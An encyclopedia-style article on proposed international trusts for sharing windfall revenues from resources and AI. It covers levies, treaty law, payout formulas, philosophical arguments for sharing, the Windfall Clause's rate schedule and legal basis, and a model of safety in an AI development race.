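# International revenue trusts for sharing windfalls from transformative technology: levies, voting rules and payouts

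## What a windfall revenue trust is

A windfall revenue trust is a proposed type of international fund. States would create it by treaty, charge a levy on very large revenues from resource extraction, energy or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and divide what remains after costs among countries by a fixed rule. The fullest version also ties votes to payment, so that a state in arrears has less say in running the fund. No such trust exists, and no known treaty or draft combines the levy, the fixed payout rule and payment-linked voting, though governments have tried several of the parts separately.

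A mineral find or a new technology can bring enormous income to a few firms and the states where they are based, while most other governments can tax none of it. This has long been true of oil and minerals. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012) that extraction supplies over half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries and over 20 percent in mining countries.

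AI may repeat the pattern. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips, and that nearly all the leading model companies are American or Chinese. Those countries can set the tax rates, while the rest pay for access. A country may also collect little tax from companies that have customers there, because a multinational can transfer its software and other intangible assets to an affiliate in a low-tax jurisdiction and book the profit there. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a modelling study, similarly finds that ordinary corporate tax reaches "an almost empty base", whereas a levy on AI revenue, or a tax withheld from payments going abroad, does reach the money.

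A country could impose that kind of levy alone. Irwin and colleagues favour a version in which each country would collect a surcharge on AI use from its own users. But the revenue depends on how much AI a country buys, so a poor country with few paying users would collect little, however well it designed the tax. A shared fund is meant to make up that shortfall.

Most current proposals would not share revenue between countries. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both floated ideas for higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI tax design, describes it as a fund that technology firms would pay into to support workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation. Governments are also negotiating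 a UN tax convention. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, writes that it would give developing countries more say over how multinationals are taxed, and that one of its two protocols covers cross-border services, including digital ones. A right to tax is valuable, but it does not give a country a share of a common fund.

### The terms

A *windfall* is income far above what was needed to prompt the investment or work that earned it. *Economic rent* is a broader term for the part of a payment that exceeds the least the owner would have accepted to supply the good. It includes modest surpluses, such as those a mine can earn for decades, that nobody would call windfalls. For natural resources, the IMF staff's *Board Paper on the Taxation of Natural Resource Rents* defines rent as the surplus that remains after all costs of production, including a normal return to capital.

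Windfalls are harder to identify in technology. Investors fund many projects that fail, partly because they hope for a very large success, so any threshold for "far above what was needed" will be partly a guess. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), a paper on sharing the gains from AI, treats the fair return to technologists as a practical matter as well as a moral one, because the research system has to keep working.

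A *levy* is a compulsory charge, usually for a stated purpose. A *royalty* is a charge on gross revenue or output that the owner of a resource collects in return for letting someone extract it. A producer owes a royalty even in a year without profit, and the same is true of a 2% levy on revenue.

*Trust* has a more exact meaning in law. The Hague Trusts Convention, which Britain adopted through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, describes a relationship in which a *settlor* places assets under the control of a *trustee*, who must manage them for a *beneficiary* or for a specified purpose. The assets are kept separate from the trustee's own estate, and the trustee must account for them. Where the convention applies, the trustee's personal creditors cannot seize them.

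In a windfall trust, the member states would be the settlors, a treaty body would be the trustee, and countries or their people would be the beneficiaries. A member could be both settlor and beneficiary. The convention also allows a settlor to keep certain powers, which matters because large states are unlikely to contribute money without keeping some say over it.

The Hague convention is still an imperfect fit. It covers trusts created voluntarily and in writing under a national law, and an outline from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) lists fiscal matters among the exclusions, so the convention is unlikely to help with collecting a levy. The founding states would have two ways around this. They could appoint an institution as trustee under one country's trust law once the money has been collected, or they could create a new international organisation whose charter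 requires it, like a trustee, to keep the fund separate, use it for fixed purposes and publish accounts. The second option would be harder to negotiate but would leave the fund less exposed to the courts and parliament of one country.

### What a treaty adds

A firm can promise by contract to give money away. The best-known such proposal is the Windfall Clause, which the EA Forum defines as a mechanism by which AI firms could commit to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. A contract binds only those who sign it, while a national law can compel every firm within the state's reach. But a later parliament can repeal that law, and foreign governments ordinarily have no standing to complain.

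A treaty gives them that standing. The basic rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which Trans-Lex reproduces in part. Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A member would therefore still owe the money if its legislature repealed the levy.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (UNHCR's copy), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented, so a country that hosts a very profitable firm can stay out of the trust. Article 36 allows the parties to grant rights to outside states, whose assent is presumed unless they indicate otherwise, so the trust could pay a poor country that never joined.

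A state's right to leave a treaty depends on the treaty's text. If the text doesn't mention withdrawal, a state can leave without the others' consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. After a serious breach, the general remedy is that the other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty with the defaulter if they all agree. This remedy is poorly suited to a late payment, so the drafters would want to write milder penalties into the treaty.

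A treaty of this kind would also bind states, leaving each member to pass its own law obliging firms to pay.

Governments have used a treaty trust before, to handle German reparations after the First World War. In the settlement, whose text the US State Department has published, Germany gave the creditor powers a "solemn undertaking" to pay a series of annuities. The creditors made the new Bank for International Settlements (BIS) their trustee, and an exhibit to the 1930 Trust Agreement set out each government's annual share, as the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1931). In its report on its first year, the BIS (1931) recorded that all the sums under its various settlements had been received and paid out on time.

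Governments had already agreed to a moratorium on the payments by the time the Chancellor spoke in November 1931. The trustee had done its job, but the payer was unwilling or unable to keep paying, which a trust deed cannot prevent.

### One dollar, from sale to payout

If an AI company sells $50 of services and the levy is 2%, the charge is $1, which then passes through five steps.

1. Assessment. The company's home state reports the $50 as covered revenue, meaning revenue that falls under the levy, and the trust adds one dollar to that state's assessed amount for the year. Reckoning dues from economic activity is ordinary practice. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, gives the example of the International Maritime Organization, which bases its members' dues on the tonnage of their merchant fleets.
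2. Collection. The trust has no tax inspectors, so the state's own tax office takes the dollar from the company and sends it on. The treaty might let the state keep a few cents, known as domestic retention. The dollar is most likely to go missing at this step.
3. Deduction of costs. The trustee pays its staff and auditors and puts something into a reserve. The remainder is the net proceeds.
4. Allocation. A formula, perhaps using population or poverty, assigns each country its share, the national allocation.
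5. Payment. The money goes to a government's treasury or, in some versions, straight to individuals.

Members' dues differ from gifts because a member that doesn't pay owes a debt, and some international bodies penalize members for unpaid debts. The United Nations suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union pauses benefits such as technical assistance. Curl reports that over three quarters of the World Health Organization's annual budget comes from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time.

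An IMF episode suggests that the last two steps need as much care as the levy. In 2009 and 2010 the IMF sold 403.3 metric tons of gold for about $15 billion, and it wanted to use part of the windfall profit to subsidise cheap loans to poor countries. It had no authority to do this directly because, according to its own account of the sales, spending the money on low-income members alone would have broken the rule of uniform treatment for all members. Its board instead approved distributing about $1.1 billion among all members in proportion to quota (a member's financial stake in the institution), once members had given assurances that they would contribute at least 90 percent of the sum to the loan fund.

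The payout went ahead in October 2012. The IMF reported that by March 2016, 145 countries holding almost 95 percent of the distribution had pledged their shares. This is mildly encouraging evidence that states will give up money they never had to raise from their own taxpayers, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up tax revenue every year. A trust's charter has to name the permitted beneficiaries at the start, because the trustee may have no power to favour the poor later.

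### The nearest things to it

The name "Windfall Trust" causes some confusion because it refers to both a proposed fund and an existing organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, sketched a fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share, with payments starting among the most economically vulnerable. The institute acknowledged in *The Windfall Trust* that "nothing of this scale has been attempted before". In late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. That organisation now does policy research and is not a fund that pays people. Its work includes a catalogue of policy ideas, presented in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. The think tank CSIS called it a "policy accelerator" when introducing its founder in *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*.

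Two proposals for treaty-scale funds come closer to a windfall revenue trust. *For an international Sustainable Union*, by Global Redistribution Advocates, proposes a treaty to coordinate new taxes on wealth, polluting fuels, financial transactions and corporate income. If every country joined, 1% of each country's national income would go into transfers distributed by population. *Chapter 2. How to Get There*, by the Global Justice Project, proposes a much larger Global Justice Fund that would tax the richest people in the world and pay every country an equal "dividend" per head. Its revenues would average 8 to 10% of world output between 2026 and 2060, compared with the less than 0.4% that development aid and international organisations together receive now.

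The Global Justice Fund and the Sustainable Union proposals both have a levy and a payout rule, but neither taxes windfall revenue specifically. Neither makes votes depend on payment, so a state that had paid nothing would keep its full voting weight. Budget decisions in the Global Justice Fund would need the support of 55% of countries representing 60% of the world's population, according to the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 3. The Global Justice Platform*. The Sustainable Union summary mentions voting only on exemptions from the scheme, and those votes are also weighted by population.

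### Four invented states

In a hypothetical example, four states have joined a trust with a 2% levy on covered revenue. State A is large and rich and hosts most of the covered firms. B is also rich, C is a middle-income producer, and D is poor and populous and has no covered revenue.

| State | Covered revenue | Population | Income per head | Assessed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600bn | 300m | $60,000 | $12bn | $6bn |
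| B | $300bn | 100m | $40,000 | $6bn | $6bn |
| C | $100bn | 200m | $10,000 | $2bn | $2bn |
| D | $0 | 400m | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000bn | 1,000m | | $20bn | $14bn |

The trust assesses $20bn and receives $14bn. A owes all of the missing $6bn. The compliance ratio, the amount paid divided by the amount assessed, is 0.5 for A and 1 for B and C. D is assessed nothing, so its ratio can't be calculated, and the treaty sets it at 1 as long as D files its reports.

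The $14bn is only about 0.05% of the four states' joint income of $26 trillion (population multiplied by income per head). Divided evenly among a billion people, the $14bn would come to $14 each before costs. A trust on these terms would modestly supplement D's budget. It could approach the scale of the Sustainable Union only with a far higher rate or far larger covered revenues.

A is in default but has paid in as much as B, which owes nothing more. The two would have equal voting weight if votes were allocated by money paid in, but A would have half of B's weight if they were allocated by compliance. Expelling A would cost the trust $6bn of its $14bn.

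## Why other countries might have a claim to the gains

State A owes the trust $12bn a year, and its government would have to explain to voters why part of that money should go abroad. Philosophers and policy researchers have suggested four main reasons: nobody made the world's natural resources, people everywhere contributed to the knowledge behind new technology, people everywhere bear its risks, and payments may persuade other governments to cooperate on safety. Each reason faces serious objections, and an argument that justifies sharing oil revenue may offer little support for sharing revenue from AI.

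### Common ownership of natural resources

The more radical version comes from a libertarian who starts from property rights and makes no appeal to sympathy for the poor. Hillel Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves and their labour, so they own what they make if they had a right to the materials.
2. All made things come ultimately from natural resources, which nobody made.
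3. Anyone who takes natural resources must leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition that goes back to the philosopher John Locke.
4. Where everything already has an owner, newcomers can't take their share, so the owners owe them its value.
5. Owners must therefore pay the value of their natural resources into a fund, ultimately a global one, in which everyone has an equal share.

Countries pay into Steiner's fund as redress for holding too much of the world's natural resources. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) describes the fund as a tax on the full rental value of those resources, so an oil state would keep only what its own labour and equipment had added.

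Steiner also counts genes as natural resources, since nobody made them. He would tax parents on the value of their children's genetic endowments and use the money to help parents whose children have poorer ones. Readers who find this absurd have some reason to doubt the third premise, at least as a rule for everything that nobody made.

A better-known proposal, the global resources dividend, would require much less. In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*, Thomas Pogge proposes that each government pay a small fraction of the value of any of its natural resources that it uses or sells. The argument again starts from Locke, who allowed people to take more than a proportional share if this left everyone better off than anyone would be under proportional shares. Locke thought this condition was met because an English day labourer lived better than a king in the Americas. Pogge replies that the condition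 clearly isn't met for the poorest people today, who could hardly be worse off. Pogge (1999), in *A Global Resources Dividend*, adds that they could rationally accept their exclusion only in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits.

Pogge proposes a rate of 1% of world income as an "initial, maximal figure". That was about $450 billion in 2005, when rich countries gave $106.5 billion in official aid. One possible component, a charge of $2 a barrel on oil, would add about five cents to a gallon of fuel. In the four-state example, 1% of joint income is $260 billion, or 13 times what the 2% levy should raise. Pogge would spend the money on meeting basic needs. If all of it went to state D, each person would receive $650, or 13% of D's average income.

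Pogge compares the stake of the poor to preferred stock, which pays its holders but gives them no vote. The poor would receive part of the value of a country's oil but have no say over whether the country drills for it.

One objection to singling out natural resources is that Japan became rich with few minerals and some oil exporters have stayed poor. *Natural Resources*, a critique of equal division, concludes that the argument for equal benefits fails on any definition of a resource, unless the term covers every good relevant to justice, in which case resources are no longer special. This conclusion is a bigger problem for Steiner than for Pogge, who doesn't claim that humanity owns the earth in common or that everyone should get an equal share.

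Governments can object more directly that the oil is theirs. On 14 December 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1803, on "permanent sovereignty over natural resources", by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, a history of the resolution, Chile proposed the principle in 1952 as part of the right of peoples to self-determination, and countries from Latin America, Africa and Asia backed further work on it. Under a levy on oil, some of the same countries would give up part of what they had campaigned to control. The resolution (United Nations, 1963) also requires states to use their sovereignty over resources for the well-being of their own people, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to pay foreigners.

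The resolution leaves room for a treaty, because a government that agrees to a levy is exercising its sovereignty. The resolution already provides for states and investors to divide profits in "proportions freely agreed upon". Pogge's scheme would also leave each government in charge of its own resources. But the resolution gives an oil state strong legal grounds for refusing to join, whatever the state may owe morally.

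### Contribution to the technology

Locke held that people may take from common resources only if they leave "enough and as good" for others. This condition gives little support for sharing AI revenue, because when a company trains a model on an encyclopedia, the encyclopedia is still there for everyone else. The case for sharing that revenue has to rest on what other people contributed.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that those who profit from AI owe a material benefit to the public at large. They reason that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back, and that wages and taxes don't fairly repay everyone who contributed. Developers build on centuries of mathematics and science, and they use data from the digital commons. They also depend on publicly funded laboratories, power grids, teachers and the miners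 who dig up rare earths.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from what others provide needn't pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers are not passive, since they process public knowledge on an industrial scale for profit. This seems right, but it shows only that developers owe something to somebody.

It is harder to show that AI companies owe something to everyone. Subsistence farmers, young children and people on remote islands may have contributed very little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a universal claim may also need the premise that humanity owns natural resources in common. Without that premise, they say the best practical course is to spread the benefits widely, because nobody can measure each person's contribution. But those contributions may still be very unequal. Much of the text on the web is in English, and a payout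 based on the origin of training data could easily send more to rich countries A and B than to country D. The contribution argument gives the trust a reason to charge AI companies, but little reason to pay the poorest countries most.

Inventors and investors can make the same argument for themselves. They contributed more to the product than anyone else did, and they would have borne the loss if it had failed. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports both sides, because it gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science and gives authors a right to protection of their "moral and material interests". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that larger contributors may deserve larger returns, but they reject exclusive claims. Their example is the Chamberlen family of London, who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three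 generations, while women and babies died in births that the instrument could have made safer. Other doctors learned of a similar device only in 1723.

Their more positive example is the three-point seat belt. A Volvo engineer invented it in 1959, and Volvo let other carmakers copy it without royalties. But Volvo shared the technology rather than paying anyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe their position as largely "mechanism agnostic", so an AI company might meet its obligation by giving poor countries free access to a good model. Supporters of the trust therefore need a separate argument for cash, and the best is probably that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most.

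### Shared risk

Few writers have developed the argument from risk in any detail. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention it only in a list of further considerations. It might go like this:

1. Advanced AI exposes people in every country to danger.
2. Most of them never agreed to this and can't avoid it.
3. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others for profit owes them compensation, even if the harm never comes.
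4. AI companies therefore owe something to people everywhere.

The first premise has reasonable support. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists cyberattacks and AI-aided biological weapons among the dangers that could cross borders.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Courts usually compensate people for injuries, not for risk alone, and drivers don't pay pedestrians for every safe journey. But most people who face the danger of traffic also use the roads, while D's people have no AI industry and no power to regulate A's. A company could also cause a disaster too large for it to pay for afterwards, so any compensation would have to come in advance.

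Even so, a levy on revenue fits this argument badly. It would charge a careful company with large sales a great deal and a reckless one with few customers nothing. A charge that rose with the hazard, or compulsory insurance, would fit better. Companies might also treat the levy as a fee for permission to take risks. And A's residents face the same danger as D's, so the payments would have to go to everyone. If the trust divided its $14bn equally per person, D would get $5.6bn.

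### Payments for safety agreements

A government can support the trust for strategic reasons without believing it owes anyone anything. Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motive behind calls to share AI's benefits. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves, and others want to advance the interests of the leading AI states, which include getting other governments to accept safety rules.

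Common safety standards could leave all states better off, but each has a reason to let the others bear the burden. A country trying to build its own AI industry may also fear that the rules would hold it back. Paying only the members of a safety agreement would make joining more attractive. Dennis and colleagues point to a proposal for a global AI agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

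Payments might also discourage a race to build powerful systems. Suppose a country could spend $5bn on a crash programme with a 10% chance of earning $100bn. Its expected gain is $5bn (10% of $100bn, minus the cost), so it would do better to accept a dependable payment worth $6bn and stay out of the race.

However, Dennis and colleagues report that in some models of AI competition, giving technology to a lagging state makes it more likely to race, because it has a better chance of winning. If shared technology raised C's chance from 10% to 20%, its expected gain from racing would be $15bn, and the $6bn would no longer be enough to deter it. Money is safer to share than chips or model designs, though C could spend the money on chips.

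Recipient countries also need to be able to rely on the payments. Leading states could stop paying once they had what they wanted, leaving countries that had planned around the money worse off than before. A treaty with a fixed payout formula would reduce that danger. Dependence on the payments also creates a risk of coercion. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that leading states could use this dependence to influence recipients.

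This argument conflicts with the moral ones over who gets paid and on what conditions. If D's people own a share of the fund, as Steiner would say of resource revenue, the trust can't withhold that share when their government turns away a safety inspector. But the payment works as an incentive only if the trust can withhold it. The money would also do the most good in states that might otherwise build dangerous systems, so C would be paid before D. The founders could divide the fund into an unconditional part and a part that depends on safety commitments, but increasing one would reduce the other.

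### Duties at home

A's government might accept much of this and still say that its own citizens come first. The philosopher John Rawls held that a society must be able to justify its inequalities to its worst-off members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* explains, Rawls meant this principle to apply only within a state. On that view, A should spend its AI revenue on its own poor, including workers who have lost their jobs to AI, before it sends anything to D.

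Pogge replies by imagining that we discovered very poor people on Venus. If we refused to help them, we would be failing in charity but not in justice, because we had no part in their poverty. Poor people on Earth, however, live under rules of trade, finance and property that rich countries largely wrote. If those rules keep them poor, rich countries are harming them, and a duty to one's compatriots doesn't excuse harming other people.

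Much depends on that condition. Pogge notes that Rawls thought local causes explained poverty, and Pogge's own evidence is more persuasive in showing that global rules contribute to poverty than in showing how much. But A can join without settling the question. It can put its own people first and still give something to others, and $12bn is $40 for each person in A.

### Gains that reach users anyway

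Economists also worry that companies keep so little of the value of their inventions that there may not be much to share. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, William Nordhaus (2005) estimated that the extra profits American firms earn from innovation are a minuscule fraction of the total benefit to society. An earlier version, from 2004, put the innovators' share at about 2.2%, which means that everyone else gained about $44 for every dollar innovators kept, mostly through lower prices and better products. A levy that discouraged useful inventions could therefore cost the world far more than it raised.

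AI's benefits show signs of spreading in this way. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business, so it doesn't show how the gains are divided between countries. People benefit from a cheaper product only if they can use it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which Dennis and colleagues put at no less than 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. Free versions help only people with electricity and an internet connection. Lower prices also don't make up for a lost job, and AI may take over work that poorer countries now do for export because their wages are low.

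An average is also weak evidence about the exceptional firms the trust is meant to charge. A true windfall is more than the return the investor needed, so taxing it shouldn't put off the next inventor. But a levy on revenue would also hit companies with huge sales and thin profits. Nordhaus's result is therefore a good reason to keep the rate on AI revenue low, though only weak support for having no levy.

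### Oil, seabed minerals and AI

| Argument | Oil | Seabed minerals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Strong morally, but states have a legal claim to the oil | Strong, with no national owner in the way | Covers only the minerals, land and energy that AI uses |
| Contribution | Weak | Weak | Strong for charging companies, weaker for paying the poorest most |
| Shared risk | Supports a charge per barrel for climate damage | Supports a charge for damage to the ocean | Supports a charge that rises with danger |
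| Strategy | Limited | Limited | Strong, if payments depend on safety commitments |

Other countries' claim to the gains is easiest to justify for seabed minerals. The law of the sea treats minerals beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind, and resolution 1803 protects only a state's own resources, so no government could say that it already owned the ore. A mining company would still deserve a return on its costs.

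Oil is a practical target. Pogge wanted to charge for resources that are easy to monitor and that the world would benefit from using less. The charge also had to be cheap to collect and have little effect on the price of basic goods. Oil meets most of these tests, though more expensive fuel can raise the price of food. AI revenue is harder to measure than oil production, and few governments want their citizens to use less AI as an end in itself.

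Under a single treaty covering all three, different payers would therefore owe money on different grounds, which is a reason to give each its own rate. The arguments offer little help in choosing those rates. Steiner's implies taking the full value of a natural resource. The contribution argument implies some share of AI revenue but gives no figure. Pogge's 1% reflects the cost of ending poverty more than the value of what the rich have taken. Pogge estimated that raising everyone to the World Bank's $2-a-day line would have taken about 0.75% of world output. The 2% in the four-state example doesn't follow from any of these arguments, and real founders would have to bargain over the number.

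## The Windfall Clause for AI developers

An AI developer could sign the Windfall Clause, a promise to share extremely large profits, without waiting for a treaty. The proposal includes a schedule of rates, which the moral arguments for sharing don't include.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a company promising that profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, would go to shareholders as usual, and anything above it to humanity as a whole. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it, because they weren't sure that directors could legally make such a promise. Cullen O'Keefe, then an intern there, researched the question in the summer of 2018. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen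 O'Keefe* (2020), he said the question had not turned out to be "a particularly hard case".

### The formula

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set out the full proposal. They wanted the formula for payments to meet six aims:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check whether a company has paid what it owes.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks astonishing today might look ordinary in a much richer world.
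- Adequacy: the payments are in proportion to the problems they are meant to address.
- Pre-windfall commitment: companies start paying small sums before their profits reach windfall size. This tests the arrangements while little is at stake, and makes it harder for a company to argue later that it never intended a binding promise.
- Incentive alignment: a company always keeps more by earning more.
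- Competitiveness: signing doesn't put a company at too great a disadvantage against rivals that haven't signed.

The illustrative formula in "The Windfall Clause" works like an income tax. It divides a company's annual pre-tax profit into bands, set as shares of gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, and applies a higher rate to each successive band.

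| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The 1% rate is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and 20% is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these numbers only as a proof of concept.

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product (GWP) is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. Almost all of it comes from the 20% band, so a company that held its profit just below 1% of GWP would owe only about $24 billion.

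When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm with profits above 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, had earned about 0.06%. Technology companies have since passed the 0.1% threshold, which was about $117 billion in 2025, when gross world product was roughly $117 trillion. Apple reported about $133 billion before tax for the financial year that ended in September 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $132 billion for 2025 even after tax. On these figures, Apple would have owed 1% of the excess, or about $160 million. Both companies were still far below the 20% band, which would have started at about $1.17 trillion.

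### What signing would cost

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that making the promise in 2019 would cost a company $649 million in 2010 dollars. They assumed that the company had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discounted future payments at 10% a year, which is about what internet software firms pay for capital. This made the payments worth $64.9 billion in 2019, before accounting for the 1% chance of owing them. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million, also in 2010 dollars.

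The calculation multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, whereas a 10% discount rate normally means dividing by 1.1. The gap becomes large over 41 years, and the usual method gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion.

The other assumptions affect the expected cost much more. With a 5% discount rate, it would be nearly $14 billion. If the rate stayed at 10% but the same payments began after 10 years instead of 41, it would be about $21 billion. If the company also put its chance of success at 10%, the expected cost would be $207 billion, far more than ordinary corporate philanthropy.

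But each of these changes raises the company's expected windfall profits in proportion to the expected cost of signing. A board facing that $207 billion cost would also expect windfall profits worth about $2.1 trillion, and in every version the company gives up just under 10% of those profits. The $649 million figure is therefore a poor guide to what signing would cost a leading developer today, though the share of profit at stake remains moderate. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall will be less willing to sign, which is why they call the project time-sensitive.

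O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise could be worth more to society than the little it costs shareholders. They say that some benefits, such as public reassurance, would arrive before any money did, and that society shouldn't discount a lasting concentration of wealth at 10% a year, as an investor would. The second argument is more persuasive, because people may not find much reassurance in a promise that nobody has tested.

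Companies might sign out of self-interest, since a pledge could please customers, help with recruitment and make governments less inclined to seize the firm. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried something similar after making huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

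### Whether directors may sign

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware law allows corporations to give to charity, but directors must act in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts mostly defer to directors on what that interest is, and they accept vague benefits such as goodwill. Gifts must also be reasonable, and courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court found a gift to a museum reasonable without settling the parties' dispute over whether it came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%.

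Under the illustrative formula, a company's payment would exceed 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. The expected cost is small at that point because a windfall is unlikely and far off.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He used them to buy 60 million shares in 2012 and another 60 million in 2013, paying six cents a share when the market prices were $34.03 and $55.12. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter conference paper by the same group, calculates that he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have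 been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the grant was reasonable in 2005 because its expected value was modest.

The comparison with stock options is good evidence that courts look at expected cost. It is less helpful for judging what the company gets in return, since options reward someone whose work can raise the share price, while a charitable promise mainly brings goodwill. The legal argument is also weakest for the companies that matter most, because a board that already expects a windfall can't say the expected cost is small.

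A shareholder who waited for the windfall before suing would probably be too late. Delaware courts usually allow three years for such claims, counted from the signing of the contract, not from each payment under it. The courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, here the body due to receive the money. The promise would probably bind the company even if it received nothing in return, because American courts generally enforce charitable pledges. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a court might depart from precedent for such a novel contract. They found Chinese law more encouraging of corporate giving, but they describe that part of their analysis as preliminary.

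### A model of an AI race

A clause might also make AI development safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tested this by adding a clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The original model has four main assumptions:

1. Each firm has a level of capability, meaning how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions.
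2. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. When *e* is 0, firms don't care who wins. When it is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

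Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second firm could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to the second firm and losing would be worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so it would overtake. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4, which is its lead divided by enmity, and at that level the risk of disaster is 60%. The second firm then gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has nothing to gain from overtaking.

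Under a windfall clause, the winning firm gives a fixed share of its prize to good causes. *Donation enmity* measures how much firms dislike donating this money. At 0, a firm values donating the money as much as keeping it, and at 1 it considers donating it no better than a disaster. The value depends partly on who chooses the causes.

Now suppose both firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.3. Losing is less painful because the loser places some value on the donated half. The leader can raise its safety to 0.68, which cuts the risk of disaster to 32%. Despite the pledge, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the other firm's rises from 0.20 to 0.41.

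Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining a clause in a wide range of cases. In their standard case, with two firms and moderate danger, both would do better by pledging the whole prize as long as donation enmity was no higher than about 0.4. They also find that a full pledge removes any reason to cut corners, because winning is then worth no more than losing.

Firms also gain more from a clause when more competitors, closer capabilities or greater enmity make the race more dangerous. With enough competitors, a firm would join even if it would rather see a rival keep the prize than have the money go to the chosen causes.

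The third finding is that firms rarely want to leave the clause after learning who is ahead. The leader might prefer a smaller pledge, but it would usually rather keep the original clause than have none. An exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions without falling behind, since the clause would only cost it money.

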